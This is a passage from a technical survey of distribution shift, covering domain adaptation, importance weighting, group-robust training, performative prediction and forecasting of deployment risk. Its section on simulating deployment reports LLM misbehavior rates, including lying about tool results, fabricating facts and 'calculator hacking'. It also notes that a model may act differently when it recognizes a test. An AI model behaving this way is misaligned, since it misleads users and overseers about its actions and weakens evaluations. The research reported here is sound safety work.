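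Some developers tried to reduce the divergence by training networks to represent inputs from $P$ and $Q$ in the same way. Han Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which this fails. In one problem of this kind, training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and deployment inputs from 1 to 2. The label is 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere, so one simple rule is right on both. Adding 1 to each training input and subtracting 1 from each deployment input spreads both evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the divergence zero. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half in training and the lower half in deployment, so a classifier that uses this representation and is perfect on $P$ is wrong on every case from $Q$, and $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1.

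*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that, in general, an algorithm without labeled examples from $Q$ needs both a small divergence and a small $\lambda$. Assuming covariate shift does not replace either condition, since that assumption allows $P$ and $Q$ to have no inputs in common. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) showed that the required sample sizes can be prohibitive even under very strong assumptions. The total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, though in some settings most of them can be unlabeled examples from $Q$.

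### How exact fitting cancels the weights

Once a network fits every training example exactly, the weighted training loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_i v_i\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i) = \frac1n\sum_i v_i \times 0 = 0,$$

whatever the weights, so long as they are positive. Every interpolating model minimizes the plain loss and every weighted version of it. Which of these models training reaches depends on the implicit bias of the algorithm, and for linear regression this is unaffected by the weights too. A weighted SGD step is still a multiple of one training input. A run that starts from zero and fits the sample must therefore end at the same minimum-norm solution as before, though it takes a different path there. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, cite a 2022 proof that general schemes of reweighting have no advantage over ERM in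 such models for this reason.

Classification losses never quite reach zero, but the effect is similar. Once an example is on the correct side by a large margin $m$, its logarithmic loss is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight $v$ turns this into

$$v\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln v)}.$$

Giving an example a weight of 256 is equivalent to reducing its margin by 5.5. Margins keep growing as training continues, so this fixed reduction matters less and less. In linear models the boundary approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which depends on the positions of the training examples but not on their weights.

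Byrd and Lipton tested whether real networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to separate 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect. For each weighting, the researchers took a majority vote over nine random seeds, and on average 82% of the 17 resulting classifiers agreed on a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different seeds agreed 78% of the time, so even an extreme change of weights mattered no more than a change of seed.

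The weights took a long time to lose their effect, which may explain why earlier studies had found them useful. Developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but on a paraphrase recognition task, its predictions under extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Weight decay, also called an $\ell_2$ penalty, preserved some of the effect because it stops margins from growing indefinitely, but dropout, which doesn't limit the size of the parameters, did not. As Byrd and Lipton point out, the designer chooses the weights to match $Q$, but how much they count then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty.

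Discarding examples from the larger class did change the final network. In the case with 950 and 50 examples, this would mean keeping 50 from each group. That sample of 100 is smaller than the effective sample size of 190, but it stays balanced throughout training because the network never fits the discarded examples.

Xu, Ye and Ruan formally proved the fading effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training stops after a finite number of steps, the benefit of weighting depends on how the weights change the margin and how well they balance the two distributions. The finding therefore still stands, but it does not cover runs that end before the network fits its data, such as a single pass over a large corpus.

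### Training for the worst group

A designer who doesn't know the proportions of the groups in deployment can prepare for the least favorable ones. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) minimizes the highest risk over a set of possible deployment distributions. If the set contains every mixture of some known groups, the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest average loss, so the training objective becomes

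$$\min_f\, \max_g\, \hat R_g(f),$$

where $\hat R_g$ is the empirical risk on group $g$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train for this by keeping a weight for each group, raising the weights of groups with high loss at every step, and scaling the SGD steps accordingly.

They tested it on three tasks with a *spurious correlation*, meaning that an irrelevant attribute usually goes with the label. In Waterbirds, waterbirds mostly appear against water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and 1,387 of 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences relate, and words such as "never" usually accompany contradictions.

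With standard settings, both ERM and DRO fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so DRO had hardly any training loss left to redistribute. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
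| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard settings, ERM's average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, which hides the failures. Regularization alone lowered worst-group accuracy on both image tasks, because a network that can no longer fit every example loses accuracy on the rare cases first. Regularization helped only when combined with DRO, which shifts the loss of accuracy to other groups. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help. DRO's gain on Waterbirds under standard settings is an exception to the general pattern. Both networks had fitted every training image, so ERM and DRO must have led to different interpolating solutions.

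Even regularized networks generalized unevenly across groups. On Waterbirds, with DRO and a strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point below in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. This adjustment, which applies structural risk minimization to groups, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

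Ordinary weights also became effective again once the researchers tuned the penalty and the stopping time. Giving each group equal total weight produced worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for DRO. On MultiNLI, the weights did slightly worse than plain ERM. All of these methods require a group label for each training example, and the researchers chose the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. A designer who has not thought of the relevant groups therefore cannot use these methods directly.

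### Why larger models can do worse

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave each group equal weight and varied model size. Larger models had lower average test error, as in double descent, but higher error on the worst group. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group and the widest more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while no interpolating model got below 42.4%.

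Their explanation is that large models tend to fit the sample in the way that requires memorizing the fewest examples. Their artificial dataset has 3,000 examples, each with 100 noisy measurements of the label (the core features) and 100 much cleaner measurements of an attribute that equals the label in 90% of cases (the spurious features). The best rule based on the core features is wrong on about 16% of examples, so an interpolating model that uses it must memorize about 480. A rule based on the attribute is wrong on 10%, which leaves only 300 to memorize. Large models used the attribute, and their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the researchers removed the spurious signal or made the groups equally large, larger models did better on every group.

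Overfitting is only part of the problem. By the same count, the attribute rule has a population risk of 10% on $P$ and the core rule 16%, so a learner that minimized population risk exactly would still use the attribute. If the attribute matches the label only half the time in deployment, the attribute rule's risk rises to 50% while the core rule's stays at 16%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss on $P$.

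For large models, discarding most of the examples from the majority groups worked better than weighting. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group. In these experiments, a designer could benefit from a large model or from all the data, but not both.

### Comparisons across many shifts

The methods above target a shift that the designer can describe. For unknown shifts, researchers have proposed many methods that typically train on several sources and look for patterns common to all of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared such methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), using seven image collections that each combined several sources, such as photographs, sketches and paintings of the same objects. They trained on all sources but one and tested on the remaining one. When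 every method had the same network and tuning effort, carefully implemented ERM did as well as the specialized methods. Much of the earlier progress had apparently come from better networks and tuning. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among trained models, because a designer has no held-out set from an unknown $Q$.

In *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues collected examples of distribution shift from real applications. In one dataset, networks are trained to detect tumour tissue in slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from another. Average accuracy was about 93% on held-out slides from the training hospitals and about 70% at the new one. The specialized methods the researchers tried did not reliably close such gaps.

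These results made population risk look like the best available guide to deployment risk, and Miller and colleagues (2021) strengthened this impression. Across many models and datasets, they found that accuracy on $Q$ was close to a linear function of accuracy on $P$, much as in the ImageNet re-test. Accuracy on $Q$ was usually well below accuracy on $P$, so the shift gap was large, but a model that was better on $P$ was usually better on $Q$ too.

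The relation has exceptions. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images, matched a conventional network's 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labeled examples. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the conventional network 25.2%. The relation therefore depends on what data the compared models were trained on. Teney and colleagues later found real datasets on which accuracy on $P$ and accuracy on $Q$ were inversely related, so choosing the model with the best held-out score meant deploying a worse one.

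By 2025, researchers were questioning the benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that many of them contain no shift that makes spurious correlations harmful. A model that relies on such correlations loses little accuracy on these benchmarks, which would explain both the strength of ERM and the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. If they are right, the 2020 comparison remains valid for the shifts it covered but is weak evidence about shifts that reverse a correlation, where group-robust methods had shown their largest gains.

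Even where the linear relation holds, it describes a trend across models of different quality. D'Amour and colleagues studied models of the same quality in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained groups of networks that differed only in the random seed. Within a group, accuracy was nearly identical on held-out data from $P$ but varied much more on stress tests, such as corrupted photographs or retinal images from a camera type missing from the training data.

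The two linear models of height in metres and inches are the simplest case, and a designer who chooses between them by held-out score is in effect picking at random. As a remedy, D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models directly for the behavior that the application requires. Later work on interpolation does not remove the difficulty, since interpolating models can differ even on $P$.

### Benign overfitting under shift

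In linear regression, it is possible to calculate how much a shift changes the cost of interpolation. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, multiply the variance of the $k$ high-variance directions, which contain the signal, by $\alpha$ in deployment and that of the low-variance tail by $\beta$. Up to constants, the noise then costs

$$\sigma^2\left(\alpha\,\frac{k}{n} + \beta\,\frac{n}{R_k}\right),$$

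where $R_k$ is the effective number of tail directions. In the earlier example, with 100 training examples, one signal direction and 10,000 tail directions, both fractions are 0.01, and the formula gives the same cost as before, about $1.0\sigma^2$, for a hundredfold rise in the tail's variance. Overfitting stays benign if $\beta$ is much smaller than $R_k/n$, so a longer tail tolerates a larger shift in the tail. It offers no protection against a larger $\alpha$.

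A shift can also help. Suppose the signal variance doubles and the tail variance falls to a tenth. With 1,000 tail directions, the excess risk from label noise falls from $0.11\sigma^2$ to $0.03\sigma^2$. With 100,000, it rises from $0.011\sigma^2$ to $0.020\sigma^2$, because the tail already contributed little. Shifts both helped and hurt linear models that interpolated CIFAR-10 images. Blurring the test images, which removes variance, raised accuracy above its level on the original images, while adding noise, which increases the tail variance, lowered it. The theory also held for neural networks when the inputs had more dimensions than there were examples. With fewer dimensions than examples, as is usual for trained networks, both kinds of shift raised the error, however wide the network was.

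This analysis assumes that $P$ and $Q$ have the same principal directions. Tang and colleagues removed that assumption and found that the tail needs many directions only in training. In deployment, the effect of the noise depends roughly on the tail's total variance. In the example, the 10,000 tail directions have a total variance of 1. If all that variance moved into one tail direction, the noise would still add only about $0.01\sigma^2$ to the deployment risk, because the fitted noise is spread evenly across the tail, with very little in any one direction.

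Ridge regression performs much worse if the tail becomes as large as the signal directions. Tang and colleagues give a case in which its excess risk is of order $1/n$ without a shift in the tail, but at least of order $1/\sqrt n$ with one, whatever the penalty. For 10,000 examples, that is at least 0.01 instead of 0.0001, ignoring constants. *Principal component regression*, which fits only the directions of highest variance, keeps the $1/n$ rate as long as the signal lies in those directions. It does so by ignoring the tail, so it generally does not interpolate the training data.

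Another approach uses some labeled examples from $Q$. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, first interpolate the data from $P$, then choose the model closest to that solution among all those that interpolate the data from $Q$. With 1,000 equally variable input directions, 100 examples from $Q$, 300 from $P$, a true coefficient vector of squared length 1 for $Q$, and noise variance 0.1, their formulas give an excess risk of 0.91 for the examples from $Q$ alone. Adding the data from $P$ lowers the excess risk to 0.71 if the squared distance between the true coefficient vectors for $P$ and $Q$ is 0.1, but raises it to 1.08 if the squared distance is 1.5. The paper also identifies "free-lunch" covariate shifts, which reduce the added variance while preserving the benefit.

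The most severe result is in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, October 2025). Each input has one strong direction, the spike, and many weak ones, and the label can depend on the two parts with different coefficients. Suppose the true coefficients point along the spike, whose variance equals the total variance of the weak directions. Without a shift, and with equal coefficients for the two parts, the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution goes to zero as the number of dimensions per example grows. But if the spike's coefficient changes at all between training and deployment, the excess risk goes to infinity in the same limit. Li and Sonthalia call this covariate shift, but it is concept shift in the usual sense because the relation between input and label changes.

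A finite example shows where the infinity comes from. Suppose there are 10,000 weak directions with variance 1 each, so the spike has variance 10,000. If the spike's coefficient rises from 1 to 1.1, the predictions along it are off by a tenth of its value, which adds $0.1^2 \times 10{,}000 = 100$ to the squared error. With a million weak directions, the same change adds 10,000. However, the variance of the labels grows just as fast. It is about 12,100 in the first case, so the added error is less than 1% of it. A model that had learned $P$ perfectly would make the same error, so overfitting does not cause it.

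A shift in the other coefficient can have the opposite effect. If the label depends on the weak directions with coefficient 1.1 and on the spike with coefficient 1 in both training and deployment, the excess risk levels off at 0.01 and overfitting is tempered. If the coefficient on the weak directions falls to 1 in deployment, the excess risk on $Q$ tends to zero, although it would not on $P$.

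## Estimating risk in deployment, and whether there is one distribution to estimate

The calculations above assume the shift is known. A developer about to release a model does not know the deployment distribution $Q$ and cannot sample from it, because nobody has used the model yet. But if an earlier model is in use, its users supply new inputs every day. In 2026, a team at OpenAI described how to use these inputs to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

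### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation. The researchers draw user messages at random from de-identified past ChatGPT conversations and keep each conversation up to and including that message. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and a separate language model, the grader, marks each reply that shows a known kind. The share of marked replies is the forecast. The researchers fix the grader's instructions in advance so that they can check the forecast after release by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

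The grader acts as a zero–one loss, so the rate of a misbehavior is a deployment risk. The old conversations are used in place of a sample from $Q$.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing hateful content or lying about what a tool returned. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts before seeing the outcomes.

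The main comparison was with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparable cases, the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. One likely reason is that a collection built from old models' failures contains few situations in which only the new model fails.

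In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts of exact rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

A much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one, did about as well as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score over all 20 was slightly worse. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the other 9. The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

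| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast that the rate of this behavior would fall, but it tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Without this behavior, the simulation and the no-change forecast would have had almost the same average score. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can currently rely on the method.

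### Changed inputs and an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions under which the model really runs. To separate these causes, the researchers ran a third measurement after the release, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product:

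$$\frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{forecast}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{rate in replay of new conversations}}}_{\text{environment}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{rate in replay of new conversations}}{\text{forecast}}}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

For example, if the forecast is 10, the replay of new conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 30, the change in inputs accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 2.5. The two factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

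The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves users, which they have since fixed. It is encouraging that the environment was the main source of error, because a developer can repair it but cannot control what users type. However, the inputs may have changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 because the products were similar. Williams and colleagues warn that the result does not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

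Tools are harder to reproduce. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulating model had only basic information, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model could also consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

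Realism also matters because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. If it does, an average over recognizable tests would estimate deployment risk poorly, however many tests it included. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the material in standard evaluations.

### Rare failures and distant benchmarks

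Deployment simulation cannot measure behaviors that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, which is a form of importance weighting. For now, developers look for rare failures with prompts designed to provoke them.

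Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a clean result on such prompts shows about a model's failure rate. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model fails on one prompt in 1,000, the probability that it passes all 520 is $0.999^{520}$, or 59%. A perfect score therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.57%. Even this bound assumes that the prompts are independent, but many benchmark prompts are variants of a few templates.

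The claim also applies only to prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of similarity based on shared words, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries; on one based on a neural network's representation of the text, they scored 0.19 and 0.055. Without an assumption connecting the two distributions, a failure rate of zero on the benchmark puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

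But the real queries were a sample of ordinary use. Benchmarks of this kind imitate attacks, and they may closely resemble real ones while having little in common with everyday questions. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check the resemblance.

### Inputs that drift with time

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat's users may differ from today's in many ways, but test data can be misleading simply because it is old.

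Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured this effect in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. In three large collections of web text, they found that the topics, grammar and vocabulary moved steadily away from those of 2013. They then trained language models with 411 million parameters on text from single years and tested them on text from other years. The added loss grew with the gap in time, and it was larger for models trained on the past and tested on the future, as is always the case in deployment, than for the reverse.

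A score that pools test questions from many years hides such trends. Suppose a model's accuracy on questions from five successive years is 80%, 78%, 76%, 74% and 72%, which gives a pooled score of 76%. If accuracy on next year's questions is 70%, the pooled score is off by six points and the latest score by two, while a straight line through the five scores predicts it exactly. But with 500 questions a year, the latest score has a standard error of about two points, compared with less than one for the pooled score.

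In tests of 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, the benefit of using recent data outweighed this disadvantage. Using the latest score instead of the pooled one cut the average error in predicting the next score by about a third for yearly scores and a fifth for monthly ones. Forecasting methods that extrapolate the whole series improved the monthly predictions further and also helped in choosing between models. With yearly data, methods that took time into account roughly halved how often the chosen model was more than two points worse than the best. The latest monthly score did not improve the choice, because much of the error it removed was shared by all the models and so did not affect their ranking.

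Whether a model does better or worse on newer data depends on the task. GPT-5.6 did worse on newer scientific papers when predicting citations, but better on newer articles when answering questions about the news.

Some of the drift comes from language models, whose output has begun to change the text on which developers train and test later models. In two of the three collections, the estimated share of AI-written text was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply.

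### When the model changes the distribution it meets

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. In such cases $Q$ depends on the deployed model. If $Q_w$ is the distribution that results from deploying parameters $w$, the model's *performative risk* is

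$$\mathrm{PR}(w) = \mathbb E_{z\sim Q_w}[\ell(w, z)].$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower risk on the distribution this model produces, so retraining on new data returns the same model.

A numerical version of one of their examples shows the difference. A bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. It predicts a default probability of $0.5 + w$ for the first group and $0.5 - w$ for the second, and sets interest rates accordingly. The real default probabilities are then $0.7 + 0.25w$ and $0.3 - 0.25w$. Under squared loss, the performative risk works out as

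$$\mathrm{PR}(w) = 0.25 - 0.4w + 0.5w^2.$$

| Model | $w$ | Predicted defaults, first group | Real defaults, first group | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained when everyone paid the same rate | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model predicts the default rates correctly. The optimal model exaggerates them but still has a lower loss, because its extreme predictions push the two groups further apart and make the outcomes easier to predict. (Squared loss measures only the accuracy of the predictions and ignores the harm to borrowers who default because of the higher rate.)

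If the bank starts with the optimal model and retrains on the data it produces, it finds a default rate of 80% in the first group and changes $w$ from 0.4 to 0.3. This change lowers the loss on those data from 0.170 to 0.160. But once the bank deploys the new model, borrowers' behavior changes and the risk rises to 0.175. The new model would have had a lower loss than the old one on a held-out set from current data, however large and fresh the set was.

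Further retraining takes $w$ to 0.275, 0.269 and so on towards the stable value, and each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the distribution responds only weakly to the model. If the loss also changes only gradually with the data, the stable and optimal models are close to each other. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality nobody can refute with the data it induces. The bank's stable model passes every test on current data even though a better model exists.

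Retraining can also fail to converge. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts 0, the outcome is 1, so retraining changes the prediction to 1. The outcome is then 0, and the cycle repeats. Abrupt responses like this occur in practice. In Wisconsin, public schools offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the real chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

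### Training on deployment data

Developers commonly deal with both drift and feedback by continuing to train on the cases the deployed model meets. Theorists measure the success of such training by its *regret*, the total loss of the models used at each step minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(w_t, z_t) - \min_{w}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(w, z_t).$$

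For convex losses, SGD with suitable step sizes has a regret of at most $DG\sqrt T$ after $T$ cases. As in the earlier bound for one pass, $D$ bounds the distance to the best model and $G$ bounds the size of the gradients. The proof is the same as for that bound, except that it omits the step that relies on independent draws from $P$. The bound therefore holds for every sequence of cases, including one that an adversary chooses or that the models influence.

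In the example with the cutoff at 0.5, a model retrained only on the latest outcome has a loss of 1 every time. A constant prediction of 0.5 would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same outcomes, so the regret is 0.75 per step. If the model predicts the average of all past outcomes, its predictions settle close to 0.5, and the regret per step goes to zero. No single model is stable in this example, but a random choice among the models from the averaging run is nearly stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that this holds for any algorithm whose regret per step goes to zero, whatever effect the models have on the data. The random choice may still be far from optimal, as the bank's stable model is.

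A regret bound limits an average over cases that have already occurred. With $D = G = 1$ and 10,000 cases, total regret is at most 100, or 0.01 per case. If the best single model in hindsight makes no errors and losses lie between 0 and 1, this allows a loss of 0.01 on every case, or a loss of 1 on 100 cases and none on the rest. The bound does not limit the loss on case 10,001. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, low regret implies a low expected loss on the next case, but continued training is most useful when this assumption fails. Regret also measures performance only relative to the best single model in the class, so if every model in the class does badly on new kinds of input, regret can be low while losses are high.

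These limits matter less when no individual decision can do much harm. In *low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that a designer can then stop worrying about the shift from past decisions to future ones. The system may perform badly for a while after its inputs change, but it adapts as training continues, and the total harm stays small because each bad decision does little. Christiano compares this to a regret bound and notes that one can usually prove little about neural networks. The argument depends heavily on the stakes being low, because a thousand one-dollar mistakes are tolerable while the system adapts, but a single irreversible disaster leaves no later cases to improve on.

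Some recent agents learn from live use without changing the weights of their language model. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools after failed tasks. One of them, MOSS, works with agent software such as OpenClaw. It tests each change against failures that occurred in use, asks the user for approval before adopting it, and can return to the earlier version if the new one malfunctions.

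A change that fixes failures can make the agent do worse on tasks where it used to succeed, so Cai and colleagues propose testing each change on both kinds of task. Suppose an agent fails on 20% of tasks, and a change raises the average reward on these by 0.3, which adds 0.06 to the overall average. If the average reward on the other 80% changes by at most 0.05 in either direction, this lowers the overall average by at most 0.04, so the net improvement is at least 0.02. The agent has to estimate these quantities from a sample of user tasks, so the rule leaves a margin for error. The guarantee assumes a fixed distribution of user tasks, and Cai and colleagues subtract an allowance for drift when the distribution changes.

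### Is there a true distribution?

Drift and feedback make $Q$ hard to estimate. In *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) raise the more basic objection that no true distribution lies behind the data, at least when the data describe people. Modelers construct distributions by choosing which cases to count and how to describe them.

The choice of cases matters most when the descriptions are detailed. Suppose a bank's records cover millions of people, but only three have a certain combination of high income and other favorable attributes, and two of those three defaulted. If the population is everyone in the records, the true default probability for this combination is 2/3. Extending the records by a few years could change it to 1/3. A sensible bank would not want its model to learn either number. The choice of description also changes the probability. A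 person's risk of lung cancer depends on whether one compares them with people of the same age, with smokers of the same age, or with smokers of the same age and diet. With enough attributes, the comparison group contains only that person.

Two standard benchmarks show how much a distribution can depend on the designer's choices. According to Thomas and colleagues, the training digits in an early handwriting competition came from census workers and the official test digits from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out census digits did much worse on the students' digits. Yann LeCun later created MNIST by mixing both groups of writers across the training and test sets, which made the two sets match. In the ImageNet re-test, even a close copy of the original procedure seems to have produced harder images. In both cases, what counted as the same distribution depended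 on details of collection that the usual notation omits, though neither case proves that no true distribution exists.

One reply is that learning theory can do without distributions. Höltgen and Williamson prove a version of Vapnik's bound for a finite population. Take a fixed set of cases and consider every way of choosing $l$ of them for training, leaving $k$ others, where $k$ is at least $l$. For a class of VC dimension $h$, the share of these choices in which some model's error rates on the two parts differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is less than

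$$9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 l/4}.$$

With $h = 10$, 10,000 training cases and 10,000 others, the error rates on the two sets differ by more than 0.19 for fewer than 2% of the possible choices of training cases. The theorem counts these choices and involves no probabilities. But in practice the training set is one choice, usually the cases that came first, and we cannot tell from a count of all possible choices whether it is typical.

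Höltgen and Williamson address this with an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. For a population of $N$ cases and a sample of $l$, the difference between the average loss in the population and in the sample has size

$$|\rho|\,\sqrt{\frac{N-l}{l}}\;\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss in the population and $\rho$ is the correlation between a case's loss and whether it is in the sample. Suppose a model errs on 10% of a million cases, so that $\sigma = 0.3$, and the sample has 10,000 cases. Under random sampling, $\rho$ is typically about 0.001 in size, and the difference is about 0.3 percentage points. If hard cases are slightly less likely to be in the sample and $\rho$ is $-0.01$, the sample's error rate is too low by three points. The formula needs no distribution $P$ or $Q$, but to use it, one must know something about how the sample came about.

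Another reply still uses probabilities but assumes less about them. A sequence of cases is *exchangeable* if every order of the same cases is equally probable. Suppose we have a model's losses on 99 held-out cases and then apply the model to one more. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest loss, so the probability that the new case has a higher loss than all the others is at most 1%. Conformal prediction, a method for attaching error margins to predictions, uses this kind of argument and needs no model of the distribution. Exchangeability is still a strong assumption, because a theorem of Bruno de Finetti shows that an endless exchangeable sequence behaves exactly like independent draws from some unknown distribution. Assuming that exchangeability holds forever therefore implies a single distribution after all. The assumption can also be false. If test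 scores were exchangeable over time, recent scores would predict the next one no better than old scores, but Thomas and colleagues found that recent scores predict it better.

A forecaster can also avoid the question of whether a true distribution exists by predicting frequencies. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was wrong either way, because anyone with the data can count the replies that the grader marked. A probability predicted for one person can't be checked like this, since a borrower, for example, either defaults or does not. Höltgen and Williamson cite research on credit, rearrest and medical data in which models with nearly equal average loss commonly gave the same person probabilities that differed by 20 to 40 percentage points. If that person has a true probability, at least one of the models is wrong about it; otherwise, the models can be compared only by their average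 performance.

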